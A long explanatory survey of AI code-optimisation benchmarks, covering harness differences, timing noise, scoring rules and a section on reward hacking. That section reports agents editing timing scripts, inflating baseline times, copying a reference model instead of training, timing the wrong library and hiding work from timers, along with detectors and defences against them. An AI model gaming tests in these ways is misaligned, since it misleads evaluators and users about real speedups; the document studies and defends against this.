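The speedup on a single task sometimes differed greatly between harnesses. Opus 4.7 sped up the text-search engine by 23.5× in OpenCode and by 1.04× in Claude Code. On a machine-learning library, Claude Code did better, with 13.0× against 5.0×. However, each figure comes from one run, and the same agent can vary as much without a change of harness. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code achieved 23.2× on a data-storage task in the main test, but only 1.65× and 2.39× when it started the same task afresh in a later pilot. The pilot's tighter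 budget may explain part of the gap.

MicroPerf-Bench, the benchmark that Zhang, Guan and colleagues built, gives steadier evidence about harnesses because every agent ran three times on each of its 65 tasks. The researchers began with seven open-source microservice applications, such as a hotel-booking system, and removed existing performance problems. They then planted faults that are common in such systems, such as splitting one request into many small calls between services. The score is the share of the planted slowdown that the agent removes:

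score = 100 × (slowed time − agent's time) / (slowed time − clean time)

In one task, a request to the hotel system took 3.78 milliseconds in the clean version and 42.07 in the slowed one. An agent that cut the slower time to 8.05 milliseconds scored 88.8. Agents may not add hardware, tune configuration settings or switch off safeguards such as logging.

Zhang and colleagues tested three harnesses with three models. The best pair, GLM-5.2 in OpenHands, scored 42.0 out of 100, and the average was 34.8. Averaged over the models, the harnesses' scores differed by at most 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, while the models' scores differed by up to 12.7. The harnesses differed much more in cost, with Claude Code using 2.8 times as many price-weighted tokens as OpenCode for about the same score. Together with the single runs in PERFOPT-Bench, this suggests that a harness can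 change the result on a particular task without being better or worse overall.

The score of 42.0 probably understates what the best current agents could do. The study tested GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In Accelerate Bench, GLM-5.2 saved 34.0% of the running time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro saved 37.9%, much less than the Claude models did.

### Why correct changes often save no time

In MicroPerf-Bench, 773 of the 1,755 runs made the system faster. Another 478, or 38% of the runs that passed every check, produced a correct, permitted change that saved no time. The problem is milder in Accelerate Bench, where 126 of the 472 correct programs were less than 1.25 times faster than the baseline.

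This happens much less often when the model doesn't have to find the slow code. In *PerfCodeBench*, a model receives one slow source file and has one attempt to return a faster version, without running any code. The 1,854 tasks cover six programming languages. In one task, the baseline matches each record in a sorted list to the latest earlier entry in another sorted list, starting a new search for each record. GPT-5.4 made the program about 16 times faster by moving through both lists together, which works because they are in order. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.4's programs were correct on 71.3% of the tasks, and about 94% of the correct ones were faster than the baseline.

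These models still had difficulty writing good code. GPT-5.4 was correct on only 2.4% of the GPU tasks. GPT-5 did best against the expert solutions, matching or beating them on 61.6% of comparable tasks. That measure leaves out many failures, so Kimi K2.6 scored 52.1% on it despite being correct on only 3.9% of all tasks.

In a whole application, a routine may take up too little of the running time for speeding it up to matter, or the program may not run the new code. While working on HPL, a program that solves large systems of equations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote a matrix-multiplication routine and then found that the compiled program was identical to the original. The application was calling a routine from a separate library, so the agent moved its optimisation to that library.

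When many requests arrive at once, even a quick operation can be the main cause of delay. In one MicroPerf-Bench task, each request to a film-review site must hold a lock while it reads five items from a cache, and only one request can hold the lock at a time. Suppose each read takes 0.2 milliseconds. Each request then holds the lock for 1 millisecond, so the service can handle at most 1,000 requests per second. If 1,200 arrive every second, the queue keeps growing, and requests spend most of their time waiting for the lock. Combining the five reads into one would raise the limit to 5,000 requests per second.

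DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in Claude Code, saw those five reads but judged from the source code that they took little time, without measuring the system under load. It wrote, "Let me leave this as is." It correctly merged seven other calls into one, but the average response time rose from 4.3 seconds to 6.0, compared with 0.03 seconds in the clean version. In another run, the same agent changed the reads and scored 100.

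Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code a tool that runs the workload and profiles the system, to test whether measurements would help. Its average score was 47.7 with the tool and between 37.9 and 40.2 in three runs without it, so the improvement is probably real even though they tried the tool only once. On one hotel task, the agent had scored zero in two of the three earlier runs because it concentrated on the calls between services. With the tool, it found that the main problem was a lock on a shared database, fixed both faults and scored 88.8. However, its results got worse on two of the seven applications.

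The evidence is less clear from runs in which agents chose whether to profile. Among the 480 Accelerate Bench runs, 44.6% of those with profiling commands produced a correct program at least 1.25 times faster, compared with 11.5% of those with no timing or profiling commands. After Liu and colleagues adjusted for the task and the model, the difference in reward between the two groups shrank by more than half, to 8.1 points, which could be due to chance.

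Agents also stop early. In MicroPerf-Bench, they used on average less than 15% of the two hours allowed, so most of them had time to measure the result and try again. Cui and colleagues tested a remedy on two PERFOPT-Bench tasks. When an agent stopped, it wrote a summary of what it had tried, what had worked and what remained to do. A new session then continued from the modified code and the summary, using either the same model and harness or a different pair. All eight of these new sessions made the program faster, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48. The researchers did not compare this with a longer first session or with a new session without the summary, so the extra time alone may explain the gains.

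## Timing noise, scoring rules and tasks already solved

The last two sections reported the benchmarks' timings and scoring rules largely without questioning them. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published an audit of GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency. They checked whether the experts' patches still speed up the code on other machines, how much a model's rank depends on the scoring rule, and how many tasks no public submission has solved. A submission here is one model's set of patches, produced in the OpenHands harness.

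### Expert patches on other machines

A reference patch is a sound target only if it makes the program faster wherever evaluators run it. Processors differ in their caches, memory speed and instructions, so a change that helps on one may do little on another. Chen and colleagues replayed all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, for 12 replays per patch. Google released the four types, two with Intel processors and two with AMD ones, between 2019 and 2025. Each machine had 64 virtual cores and 256 gigabytes of memory. Shetty and colleagues had used one of these types in their experiments, as had Ma and colleagues.

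The team then checked whether each task still met the condition that had originally qualified it for its benchmark:

- In GSO, the expert's version must be at least 1.2 times faster on every selected performance test (1.1 times for some tasks with few tests).
- In SWE-Perf, the timings must support a gain of more than 5% on every selected unit test.
- In SWE-fficiency, the time saved must exceed twice the standard deviation of the new running times.

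| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert patches | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Ran properly in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Beat the baseline in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the original condition in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median variation between replays (standard deviation) | 3.81 points | 1.41 points | 2.41 points |

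Six patches failed to run properly, for reasons such as missing data or software and, in one case, a processor instruction that doesn't work on every machine. The auditors reported all six to the benchmarks' maintainers.

The GSO figure of 39 makes the benchmark look worse than it is. The typical expert patch more than halved the running time, and 91 of the 102 beat the baseline every time. But a task fails the check if any test falls below the required speedup in any replay. Suppose a task has ten tests, each with an independent 99% chance of meeting the condition in any one replay. The task then passes all 120 checks only 30% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their strict rule may exclude usable tasks, so the other 63 GSO tasks are not all faulty.

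Still, a lost speedup can distort the scores. If the expert's version is no faster than the baseline on the evaluator's machine, an agent can match it without changing anything. GSO's published formula would count the unchanged code as a success, and SWE-fficiency's would give it a ratio of 1. This problem occurred in at least one replay for 28 SWE-fficiency tasks and for seven of the GSO tasks that ran properly.

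The audit is consistent with the finding by Shetty and colleagues that scores relative to an expert vary less between machines. They compared an agent's version with the expert's on the same machine, and the relative speed of the two can stay about the same even on machines where both gain less.

### Why SWE-Perf's gains disappear

SWE-Perf's gains are so small that timing noise hides them. The replays of a typical task varied by 1.41 percentage points, less than in the other two benchmarks, but the median gain was only 0.03%. Of the 138 tasks that ran, 101 had a median within five points of zero. A SWE-Perf unit test takes 0.28 seconds on average, so a 5% gain saves 14 milliseconds and a 0.03% gain saves less than a tenth of a millisecond.

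He and colleagues use a conservative measure that understates the typical saving. That cannot be the whole explanation, because every test had to show a gain above 5% by the same measure to enter the benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the benchmark was built, with ordinary unit tests as workloads and a low threshold for the gain. Selecting tests that happened to run quickly on the new version probably made this worse.

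More repetitions would not fix these tasks. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so a gain of 0.03% would need almost 9,000 replays to stand out clearly from a variation of 1.41 points. Even then, repetition would remove only random error, not real differences between processors.

Averages over the whole benchmark vary less than scores on single tasks. If timing errors on different tasks are independent, a variation of 1.41 points per task shrinks to about 0.12 points in an average over 140 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores of 2.26% in OpenHands and 0.41% in Agentless therefore probably differ by more than timing noise. In the easier setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.24% and Claude 4 Opus's 1.28% are effectively tied.

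### The same fault in benchmarks of short programs

Weak workloads are even more common in the older benchmarks of short programs. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,538 tasks from EffiBench, Mercury, ENAMEL and EvalPerf. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. The team ran each solution 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, and the second was significantly faster on only 94 tasks, or 6.1%. A significance test at the 5% level can flag up to about 5% of pairs by chance even if none of them differ, so 6.1% is little more than chance alone could produce.

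To find out why, the researchers read 308 of the pairs that showed no difference. In 99 of them, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful improvement. One from Mercury only reordered the program's conditions. The other 209 had a plausible improvement, such as a better algorithm, but the test inputs were too small or too easy to reveal it. Le and colleagues then had language models write more demanding tests for 1,345 tasks, which exposed a significant speedup on about a quarter of the tasks.

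The 6.1% reflects EffiBench more than the other three benchmarks. EffiBench supplies 1,000 of the 1,538 tasks, and according to Le and colleagues its supposedly faster solutions came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model with no special skill at optimisation. EvalPerf scores programs by counting processor instructions, so noise in running times affects its published results less. The finding is most damaging for EffiBench and Mercury, which time each program only once.

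### Different rules, different rankings

Eight models had public results on both GSO and SWE-fficiency by the end of April 2026. The first two columns of the table give their official ranks. The last two come from an experiment, described below, in which Chen and colleagues limited how much a single task can lower the SWE-fficiency score.

| Model | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency score | Rank with limited penalty | Score with limited penalty |
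|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 0.155 | 1 | 0.952 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 0.148 | 2 | 0.944 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.225 | 3 | 0.904 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 0.102 | 4 | 0.888 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.116 | 7 | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 6 | 0.106 | 6 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 0.157 | 5 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 8 | 0.031 | 8 | 0.613 |

The two official rankings of the eight models order nine of the 28 pairs differently. GPT-5 is second to last in one ranking and second in the other.

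The benchmarks have different tasks, so some disagreement is natural. To see how much came from the scoring, the auditors kept each model's results and changed only the scoring rule. GSO's rule counts the tasks where a model matches the expert. When they applied it to the SWE-fficiency results too, the number of model pairs that the two benchmarks ranked differently fell from nine to six. When they instead applied SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean to the GSO results, the number rose from nine to 11.

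### How one task can outweigh hundreds

SWE-fficiency's score is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/speedup ratio, so a task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum and a task at the 0.001 floor adds 1,000. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 of the 498 tasks and falls to the floor on the other:

score = 498 / (497 × 1 + 1 × 1,000) = 498 / 1,497 = 0.33

The agent can't make up the loss on other tasks. Code twice as fast as the expert's reduces a task's contribution from 1 to 0.5, and code ten times as fast reduces it to 0.1. Even with infinitely fast code on the other 497 tasks, the score would be 498/1,000, or just under 0.5.

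Real submissions come close to this example. Claude Opus 4.5 had a ratio of 0.00134 on one task, and that task supplied 33.6% of the sum in its official score. Without that task, its score would have been about 0.34 instead of 0.225. Across the eight submissions, the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, although they make up 2% of the benchmark.

Ma and colleagues introduced the floor of 0.001 to stop near-zero ratios from dominating, but with 498 tasks it is too low to do that. Some expert speedups are very large, up to 249,000×. An agent that made the program in that last case 200 times faster would have a ratio of 0.0008 and score the minimum. But an agent whose patch broke the tests on a task where the expert gained only 1.2× would have a ratio of 1/1.2, or 0.83. The largest penalties therefore depend more on how much the expert gained than on how badly the agent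 did.

Chen and colleagues tried raising the floor to 0.5. Matching the expert adds 1 to the sum, a very poor result then adds at most 2, and a very good one can add almost 0, so the largest penalty is about equal to the largest reward. Six of the eight models changed rank, and eight of the 28 pairs of models switched order. The new ranking is much closer to GSO's, with the same first four models and only three pairs in a different order.

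A floor of 0.5 brings the scores closer to how often the models succeed, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each beat the expert on slightly more than half of the tasks. But the auditors don't propose 0.5 as the correct value. It gives a patch with slightly less than half the expert's speedup the same score as one with a thousandth of it, and no score can fall below 0.5.

### The case for harsh penalties

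As of early July 2026, the benchmarks' designers had not replied to the paper by Chen and colleagues on its public discussion page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI research. The designers give reasons for their scoring rules in their own papers, but a stronger defence is possible.

Suppose each of the 498 workloads takes one second with the expert's patch. If an agent's version takes one second on 497 of them and 1,000 seconds on the last, the set takes 1,497 seconds instead of 498. The agent's code runs the set at 0.33 of the expert's speed, which is the harmonic mean of its speed ratios on the individual workloads. For someone who ran the workloads in those proportions, the slow task would account for most of the computing bill, and a score that gave it little weight would be wrong.

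Hardly anyone runs the workloads in those proportions, which weakens this defence. Ma and colleagues wrote each script to demonstrate one improvement, and the scripts take up to 257 seconds. Nothing suggests that users call a function more often because an expert once made it 249,000 times faster, but the harmonic mean effectively assumes this.

Shetty and colleagues use the harmonic mean within each GSO task for a different reason: to stop large gains from hiding a slowdown. They rejected a geometric mean that is lower when the speedups vary widely, because it would penalise an unusually large gain as well as a slowdown.

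This argument suits GSO better than SWE-fficiency. GSO applies the harmonic mean to several tests of the same patch, so a very low value usually means that the patch made something slower. A low value also cannot reduce the overall score much, because at worst the task counts as one failure, worth just under one percentage point. In SWE-fficiency, only 1% of Opus 4.5's patches passed the tests but ran slower than the original code. Most of the model's very low ratios probably come from missing large speedups, which leaves users no worse off.

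A harmonic mean can avoid giving a few tasks so much weight if scores have a lower limit. In Accelerate Bench, whose ranking also changes with the choice of average, Liu and colleagues count failed programs and those slower than the baseline as a speedup of 1×. Each task then adds between 0 and 1 to the sum of reciprocals, so even a complete failure counts for no more than its equal share. The limit of 1× is natural because they compare programs with the baseline. A ratio to the expert's speedup has no natural lower limit, so the designer has to choose one.

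GSO's all-or-nothing rule is useful for measuring how often an agent matches a human expert. Estimating how much computing time the agent would save requires a measure that gives partial credit.

### How much is left to solve

The final part of the audit covers the 450 tasks that passed every replay, 39 from GSO and 411 from SWE-fficiency. For each task, Chen and colleagues took the best result from ten public submissions.

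| At least one of ten submissions | GSO | SWE-fficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched or beat the expert | 30 of 39 | 354 of 411 | 384 of 450 (85.3%) |
| Fell short of the expert | 9 of 39 | 57 of 411 | 66 of 450 (14.7%) |

All 450 tasks had at least one correct patch, and 449 had one that beat the baseline. Even on the 66 tasks in the second row, the best patch was usually close to the expert's in speed. The median was 85.3% of the expert's speed in GSO and 87.9% in SWE-fficiency, where only nine of the best patches were less than half as fast as the expert's.

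The 85.3% is much higher than any single agent's success rate. GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 52% of SWE-fficiency tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the expert on 41.2% of GSO tasks. Pooling raises the figure because a task counts as solved if any of the ten submissions succeeded. If ten agents each solved a random 17.5% of the tasks, together they would solve about 85%. Real agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, so their individual rates must be higher to reach the same total, but the pooled figure alone doesn't show how much higher. Pooling also gives patches close to the threshold ten chances of a favourable timing.

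Repeated attempts by the same model have a similar effect. When Shetty and colleagues tested o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSO, the share of tasks solved at least once rose from under 4% with one attempt to over 12% with eight. Snorkel AI (2026) separates reliability from luck in its coding benchmark by reporting both the share of tasks a model solves in at least one of three attempts and the share it solves in all three. For a model with a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, these would be 87.5% and 12.5%.

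A user with a good workload and thorough tests could partly achieve the pooled figure by running ten agents, timing all their patches and keeping the fastest correct one, at roughly ten times the cost. They would need the tests to choose a patch safely.

The audit also suggests that choosing the wrong kind of optimisation only partly explains why agents left 66 tasks unsolved. The auditors had GPT-5.5 classify the expert's patch and the best public agent patch for each of these tasks by kind of optimisation, such as a change to the algorithm or to memory use. The two patches had the same classification on 32 tasks, but the agent's was still slower, with a median speed of 89.8% of the expert's. Where the agent had tried a different kind of optimisation, the median was 81.1%.

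Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks may soon need harder targets. One option is to replace the expert's patch with the fastest correct patch anyone has submitted. That would keep the benchmarks difficult but make them partly competitive.

### More reliable timing and reporting

The PIE benchmark removes timing noise by simulating a processor in gem5, but Shetty and colleagues note that such methods do not scale to large codebases. Researchers who time programs on real machines have to control the conditions instead. In SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues give each program its own four virtual cores, each on a separate physical core, and a fixed 16 gigabytes of nearby memory. They reserve other cores for the software that manages the tests, and install everything the program needs before timing begins.

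*PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the speed and energy use of their code, takes further precautions. Its software measures one program at a time, does not start while any core is more than 60% busy, and repeats every measurement seven times. Models whose results differ by less than a set margin count as tied. The researchers also checked the output of 735 programs at the full problem size used for timing. Two solar system simulations written by Grok 4.6 put Jupiter in slightly the wrong place. They had passed a short test, but their errors exceeded the permitted limit after 15 million steps.

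These methods can make the timing of a given patch very consistent. Ma and colleagues timed patches from three agents three times and report that the scores varied by less than 0.5%. They conclude that differences in rank reflect real differences in ability, but their test used one type of machine and did not ask the agents to write new patches. They also give Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenHands a score of 0.041 in the main results and 0.0079 in the timing test, a gap far too large to be timing noise. They do not explain the difference, which could come from another set of patches or an earlier version of the benchmark.

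Evaluators therefore need to repeat the agent's work as well as the timing. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels, explicitly distinguishes the two. It warms up each kernel and averages many executions, but its main results come from one attempt by each agent, because repeating them all would cost too much. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* has only 34 tasks, each lasting up to 20 hours, and runs every model five times on each task. Its main score is the average of the five runs, and it reports the best and worst results separately.

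The most useful remedy for benchmarks based on old commits is to check the tasks before testing any agents. Designers could replay each expert patch on several types of machine and keep the task only if the gain is well above the variation. Chen and colleagues also recommend marking which tasks have passed and publishing each task's weight in the final score. Readers could then see that a third of Opus 4.5's score on SWE-fficiency depended on a single task.

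## Speedups that exploit the test

Careful timing doesn't show whether a model got its speedup by reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same problem in training, where a model can converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. In an optimisation task, the reward is the measured speedup, and a model can raise it by interfering with the clock, slowing down the baseline or skipping part of the calculation.

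*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a matrix multiplication run four times faster. The agent read the timing script, cut the number of repetitions from ten to two and added 50 milliseconds to the baseline's time. It had reasoned that changing the repetitions was "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm". If both versions of a program really took 12.5 milliseconds, adding 50 milliseconds to the baseline's time would alone produce an apparent speedup of 62.5/12.5, or 5×. The agent's reported speedup was 5.1×, of which its changes to the script accounted for 4.7×.

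### Specialisation or hacking

Editing the timing script is plainly cheating. Other cases are harder to judge, because performance engineers also exploit what they know about a program's inputs. Cui and colleagues suggest asking whether an optimisation would give a similar gain if the evaluator replaced the benchmark's data with equivalent data.

Caching, or storing results for reuse, may speed up normal use or only the benchmark. Suppose a function takes 100 milliseconds and 30% of the calls in normal use repeat an earlier input. Caching reduces the average to about 70 milliseconds per call, a speedup of 1.43×. But if an evaluator times the function 50 times on the same input to reduce noise, every call after the first takes almost no time, and the measured speedup would be almost 50×. Users would still get 1.43×, or no speedup if their inputs never repeat.

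Tuning a program to a known production workload is ordinary engineering, as long as the program stays correct on other inputs. A company that always multiplies matrices of one size loses nothing if its kernel is slow on other sizes. But if the task was to improve a general-purpose library, a speedup measured on that one size would overstate the gain for most users. Cui and colleagues conclude that designers must decide whether their benchmark measures performance on one workload or a family of workloads, and tell the agent which.

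A program that recognises the benchmark's own inputs has no practical use. In one run that Cui and colleagues examined, the agent left the test code alone but studied how it called the program, then rewrote the program to suit those calls. For one task, their revised rules forbid a dictionary from calculating a value from its key instead of looking it up. That shortcut would work if the benchmark filled the dictionary using a fixed formula, but it would return wrong values for other data.

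### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs. Sakana said its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that outside researchers could not confirm the speedups. Sakana then apologised and acknowledged that the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

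The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's list of common KernelBench hacks includes a kernel that does nothing but passes because the evaluation code reads its output from memory that still holds an earlier correct answer. In other cases, the model writes a kernel but never calls it, or calls a standard library instead of writing one.

Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana re-examined the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). Their new system averaged a 3.13× speedup on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels, and 1.49× after they removed the tasks they considered contaminated. They based their filters on those of METR, which had found problems in about 40 KernelBench tasks during its study *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025).

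Some of the removed tasks were themselves at fault, so the fall from 3.13× to 1.49× does not measure how much the system cheated. One task applies softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, to a list containing a single number. The answer is always 1, so the task's result does not depend on its input. A kernel that wrote out the resulting constant ran 123.6 times faster than PyTorch and was correct. Lange and colleagues' other published example of a cheating kernel multiplies by a diagonal matrix without processing the zeros, and runs 51 times faster. Ouyang and colleagues had presented the same idea as a clever use of the matrix's structure. Lange and colleagues excluded more than 80 tasks, most of them only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rated the baseline inefficient.

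Their replacement, robust-kbench, checks each kernel with several input sizes and starting states. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust a network. The system's best kernels for the forward pass, which computes a network's output, ran up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch. The team then took kernels tuned on one input size and timed them on others. Kernels for two simple operations lost performance on the new sizes, while one for a larger block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. The simple kernels may still suit someone who always uses the original size, so varying the inputs can reveal narrow tuning but doesn't prove that a model cheated.

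### Skipping the training run

RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, includes two scored on running time, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In one, the agent writes a GPU kernel that computes running totals. In the other, it speeds up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on new data). The script must produce nearly the same weights (the numbers that make up the model) as a reference version.

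An agent can meet that condition by copying the reference model without doing any training. Neev Parikh of METR described one such case in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?* and said the researchers had not expected it. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, says METR later reported that OpenAI's o3 hacked the task in almost every run.

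The replication ran o3 ten times under each of several prompts and had another model judge the transcripts.

- With the original instructions, the judge classed all ten runs as hacks.
- An explicit instruction not to copy the reference model made no difference.
- A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the hacks to three runs out of ten.
- When the prompt read like a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to hacking.

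With ten runs per prompt, a fall from ten hacks to three is unlikely to be chance, although the judge had been tested on only a few examples beforehand. The warning contained no new information about how to do the task. A direct ban on copying had already failed, so o3 probably did not misunderstand the rules in the earlier runs.

### GSO's HackDetector

HackDetector, which Shetty and Jain released in November 2025 to produce GSO's hack-adjusted scores, uses GPT-5 to judge whether a submitted patch is an improvement or a hack. GPT-5 receives the submitted patch, the expert's patch, the performance tests and a list of criteria for the decision. It judges each patch several times independently, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict.

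Shetty and Jain ran the detector on every GSO task that a group of leading models had attempted. On average, it classed 30% of a model's attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts, so only about two-fifths of the hacks failed the tests. For o3, hacks that passed reached 30% of attempts.

The speed requirement removed many more hacks, because crude tricks rarely reach 95% of the expert's speedup. Hacks that passed both the correctness tests and the speed requirement made up 1% to 5% of attempts. That can still affect a ranking, since five percentage points are a fifth of the score of a model that solves 25% of the tasks. After the adjustment, o3 dropped from second place to sixth.

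In one published case, o3 made Python load a different copy of NumPy from the one it was supposed to improve, so the tests timed the wrong code. Another case is less clear. NumPy's exponential function was slow on 16-bit numbers, which have only 65,536 possible values, and GPT-5 wrote a replacement that looked up the answers in a precomputed table. Lookup tables are a standard optimisation, and this one gives usable answers for every 16-bit input. But the patch replaced the public function with a wrapper that lacked some of the original's behaviour and sped up only the default case. Shetty and Jain class it as a hack, though another reviewer might call it a narrow optimisation with a compatibility bug.

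A majority vote helps only if the judge's mistakes are independent. If each verdict had an 80% chance of being right, a majority of five independent verdicts would be right 94% of the time. But HackDetector runs the same model on the same patch each time, so if GPT-5 misses a hack once, it may miss it every time. The detector's confidence figure is the share of verdicts that agree with the majority, so it measures the judge's consistency, not its accuracy.

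Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by manually checking hundreds of detected hacks. This can reveal honest patches that the detector wrongly flagged, but finding missed hacks requires checking the patches it cleared. Outsiders can now check those too, because Shetty and colleagues released GSO's evaluation logs and transcripts in December 2025.

### PERFOPT-Bench's audit

Cui and colleagues audited PERFOPT-Bench after a few agents reported speedups that normal optimisation could hardly explain. They list seven shortcuts among the 84 agent-task combinations, six by GPT-5.5 and one by Kimi K2.6. Some programs produced the expected answers without doing the calculation, some skipped required operations, and one substituted a file that the build process should have created.

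The largest speedup among these cases was 492.8×. The researchers discarded the results, updated the task descriptions to forbid the shortcuts and evaluated the agents again. Six of the seven cases then gave a valid result, the highest being 13.1×. The seventh, a 110× speedup on the climate model, had no valid replacement.

The shortcuts also hid differences in ability. On a task that involves solving large systems of equations, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had found the same shortcut for producing the answers. Under the stricter rules, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness made the program 13.1 times faster, while Kimi K2.6's version ran slightly slower than the baseline.

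GPT-5.5 accounted for 24 of the 84 combinations, so it took a shortcut in a quarter of them. Cui and colleagues do not present this as a measured rate, because they inspected only some of the transcripts and one expert reviewed the suspicious cases. They might have missed a shortcut that raised a speedup from 2× to a believable 4×. They also suggest that a capable agent may find more shortcuts because it searches more aggressively for ways to raise the score.

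### Rates in newer models

Hacking rates depend heavily on what researchers count as hacking. While building *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's team had agents optimise its kernels and flagged 14.5% of their submissions for reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* counts any change that improves the result on public tests but not on private ones, and so classes 73.8% of the optimisations on KernelBench as hacks. That count includes ordinary overfitting, such as honest tuning to a size that the private tests do not use, so the figure is not comparable with HackDetector's 30%.

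The same study found that the share of hacks rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. Extra rounds of feedback helped agents find real speedups in PerfAgent, but they also give an agent more chances to fit its code to the public test. Asking the model to review its own work for hacks lowered the rate on KernelBench by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but raised the rate in other settings.

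Results from 2026 show that hacks still get past correctness tests. In the PerfAgent harness, about one in nine of GPT-5.1's successes on GSO was a detected hack. *InferenceBench* (2026), in which agents speed up the software that runs a language model, reports an extreme case from GPT-5.3 Codex. Its server reported 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second and a delay of 6.4 nanoseconds per token. A 2-gigahertz processor completes about 13 clock cycles in that time, far too few to run a language model. The server still passed the quality check with 122 of 500 questions correct, against a threshold of 121.6.

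These figures come from models released before the strongest ones of late 2026. General measures of cheating, such as the tracker the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, cover newer models, but they are not specific to optimisation, so they cannot show how often those models fake a speedup.

### What each defence catches

Hidden inputs are test data that the agent never sees. A private verifier, like the one in Accelerate Bench, is a scoring program that the agent cannot read or change. In an audit, a person or a model reads the submitted code and preferably the transcript. The table shows how each defence, used alone, would deal with four kinds of hack.

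| Hack | Hidden inputs | Private verifier | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing answers to the public tests | Catch it | Misses it if it reuses the public inputs | Usually catches it |
| Editing the timing script | Miss it if the edited script is still in use | Catches it | Usually catches it |
| Reusing a result between timed runs | Catch it only if the input changes every run | Misses it if it repeats one input | Usually catches it |
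| Removing a feature that no test uses | Miss it | Misses it | May catch it |

A verifier must also guard against the program it times, because the two often run on the same machine. In SOL-ExecBench, some kernels replaced the timing function while they ran, and others moved their work to a queue that the timer did not measure. NVIDIA's harness now checks that the timing functions are unaltered and waits for hidden work to finish. It also copies the inputs to a new memory address before every timed run, so a kernel cannot use the old address to find a stored answer.

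Such rules can also exclude legitimate optimisations. The harness bans kernels from using several work queues at once, although this can help keep a GPU busy. NVIDIA's team accepts the restriction because kernels for large language models usually gain little from using several queues.

Hardware limits provide another check. If a kernel appears to run faster than the hardware allows, NVIDIA's team investigates both the kernel and the estimated limit. A kernel could legitimately beat the estimate by exploiting a pattern in the numbers, such as the zeros in a diagonal matrix. This check doesn't catch hacks that stay slower than the limit.

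Audits can catch hacks that no test anticipated, but they depend on the reader noticing them. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench contained precompiled machine code disguised as text, which made reading the source code almost useless. NVIDIA uses a model to screen every submission, and a person reviews any kernel that might become a new baseline.

Evidence about model judges comes mostly from general coding tasks and is mixed. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments* (2026), the best judge caught 63% of hacks when given several transcripts to compare and 45% when given one at a time. HackDetector's judge has the expert's patch for comparison, which may make hacks easier to spot but could also make a sound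 solution look too suspicious if it differs from the expert's.

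## Speed alongside memory, energy and maintainability

A genuine speedup can still have drawbacks that the score doesn't measure. The hash set in the first section, for example, needs extra memory. Other optimisations use more electricity or make the code harder to change.

### Constraints, weighted sums and Pareto sets

Suppose a program takes 60 seconds and uses 8 gigabytes of memory. Three patches all pass the correctness tests.

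| Version | Running time | Speedup | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 s | 1× | 8 GB |
| Patch A | 15 s | 4× | 24 GB (3×) |
| Patch B | 30 s | 2× | 8 GB (1×) |
| Patch C | 40 s | 1.5× | 16 GB (2×) |

A benchmark designer can treat memory as a constraint, as most benchmarks already treat correctness. A patch that exceeds the limit fails, and staying far below the limit doesn't improve its score. Suppose patch A is faster than patch B but uses more memory. If the limit is 16 gigabytes and A exceeds it, B wins, but raising the limit to 32 gigabytes could let A win.

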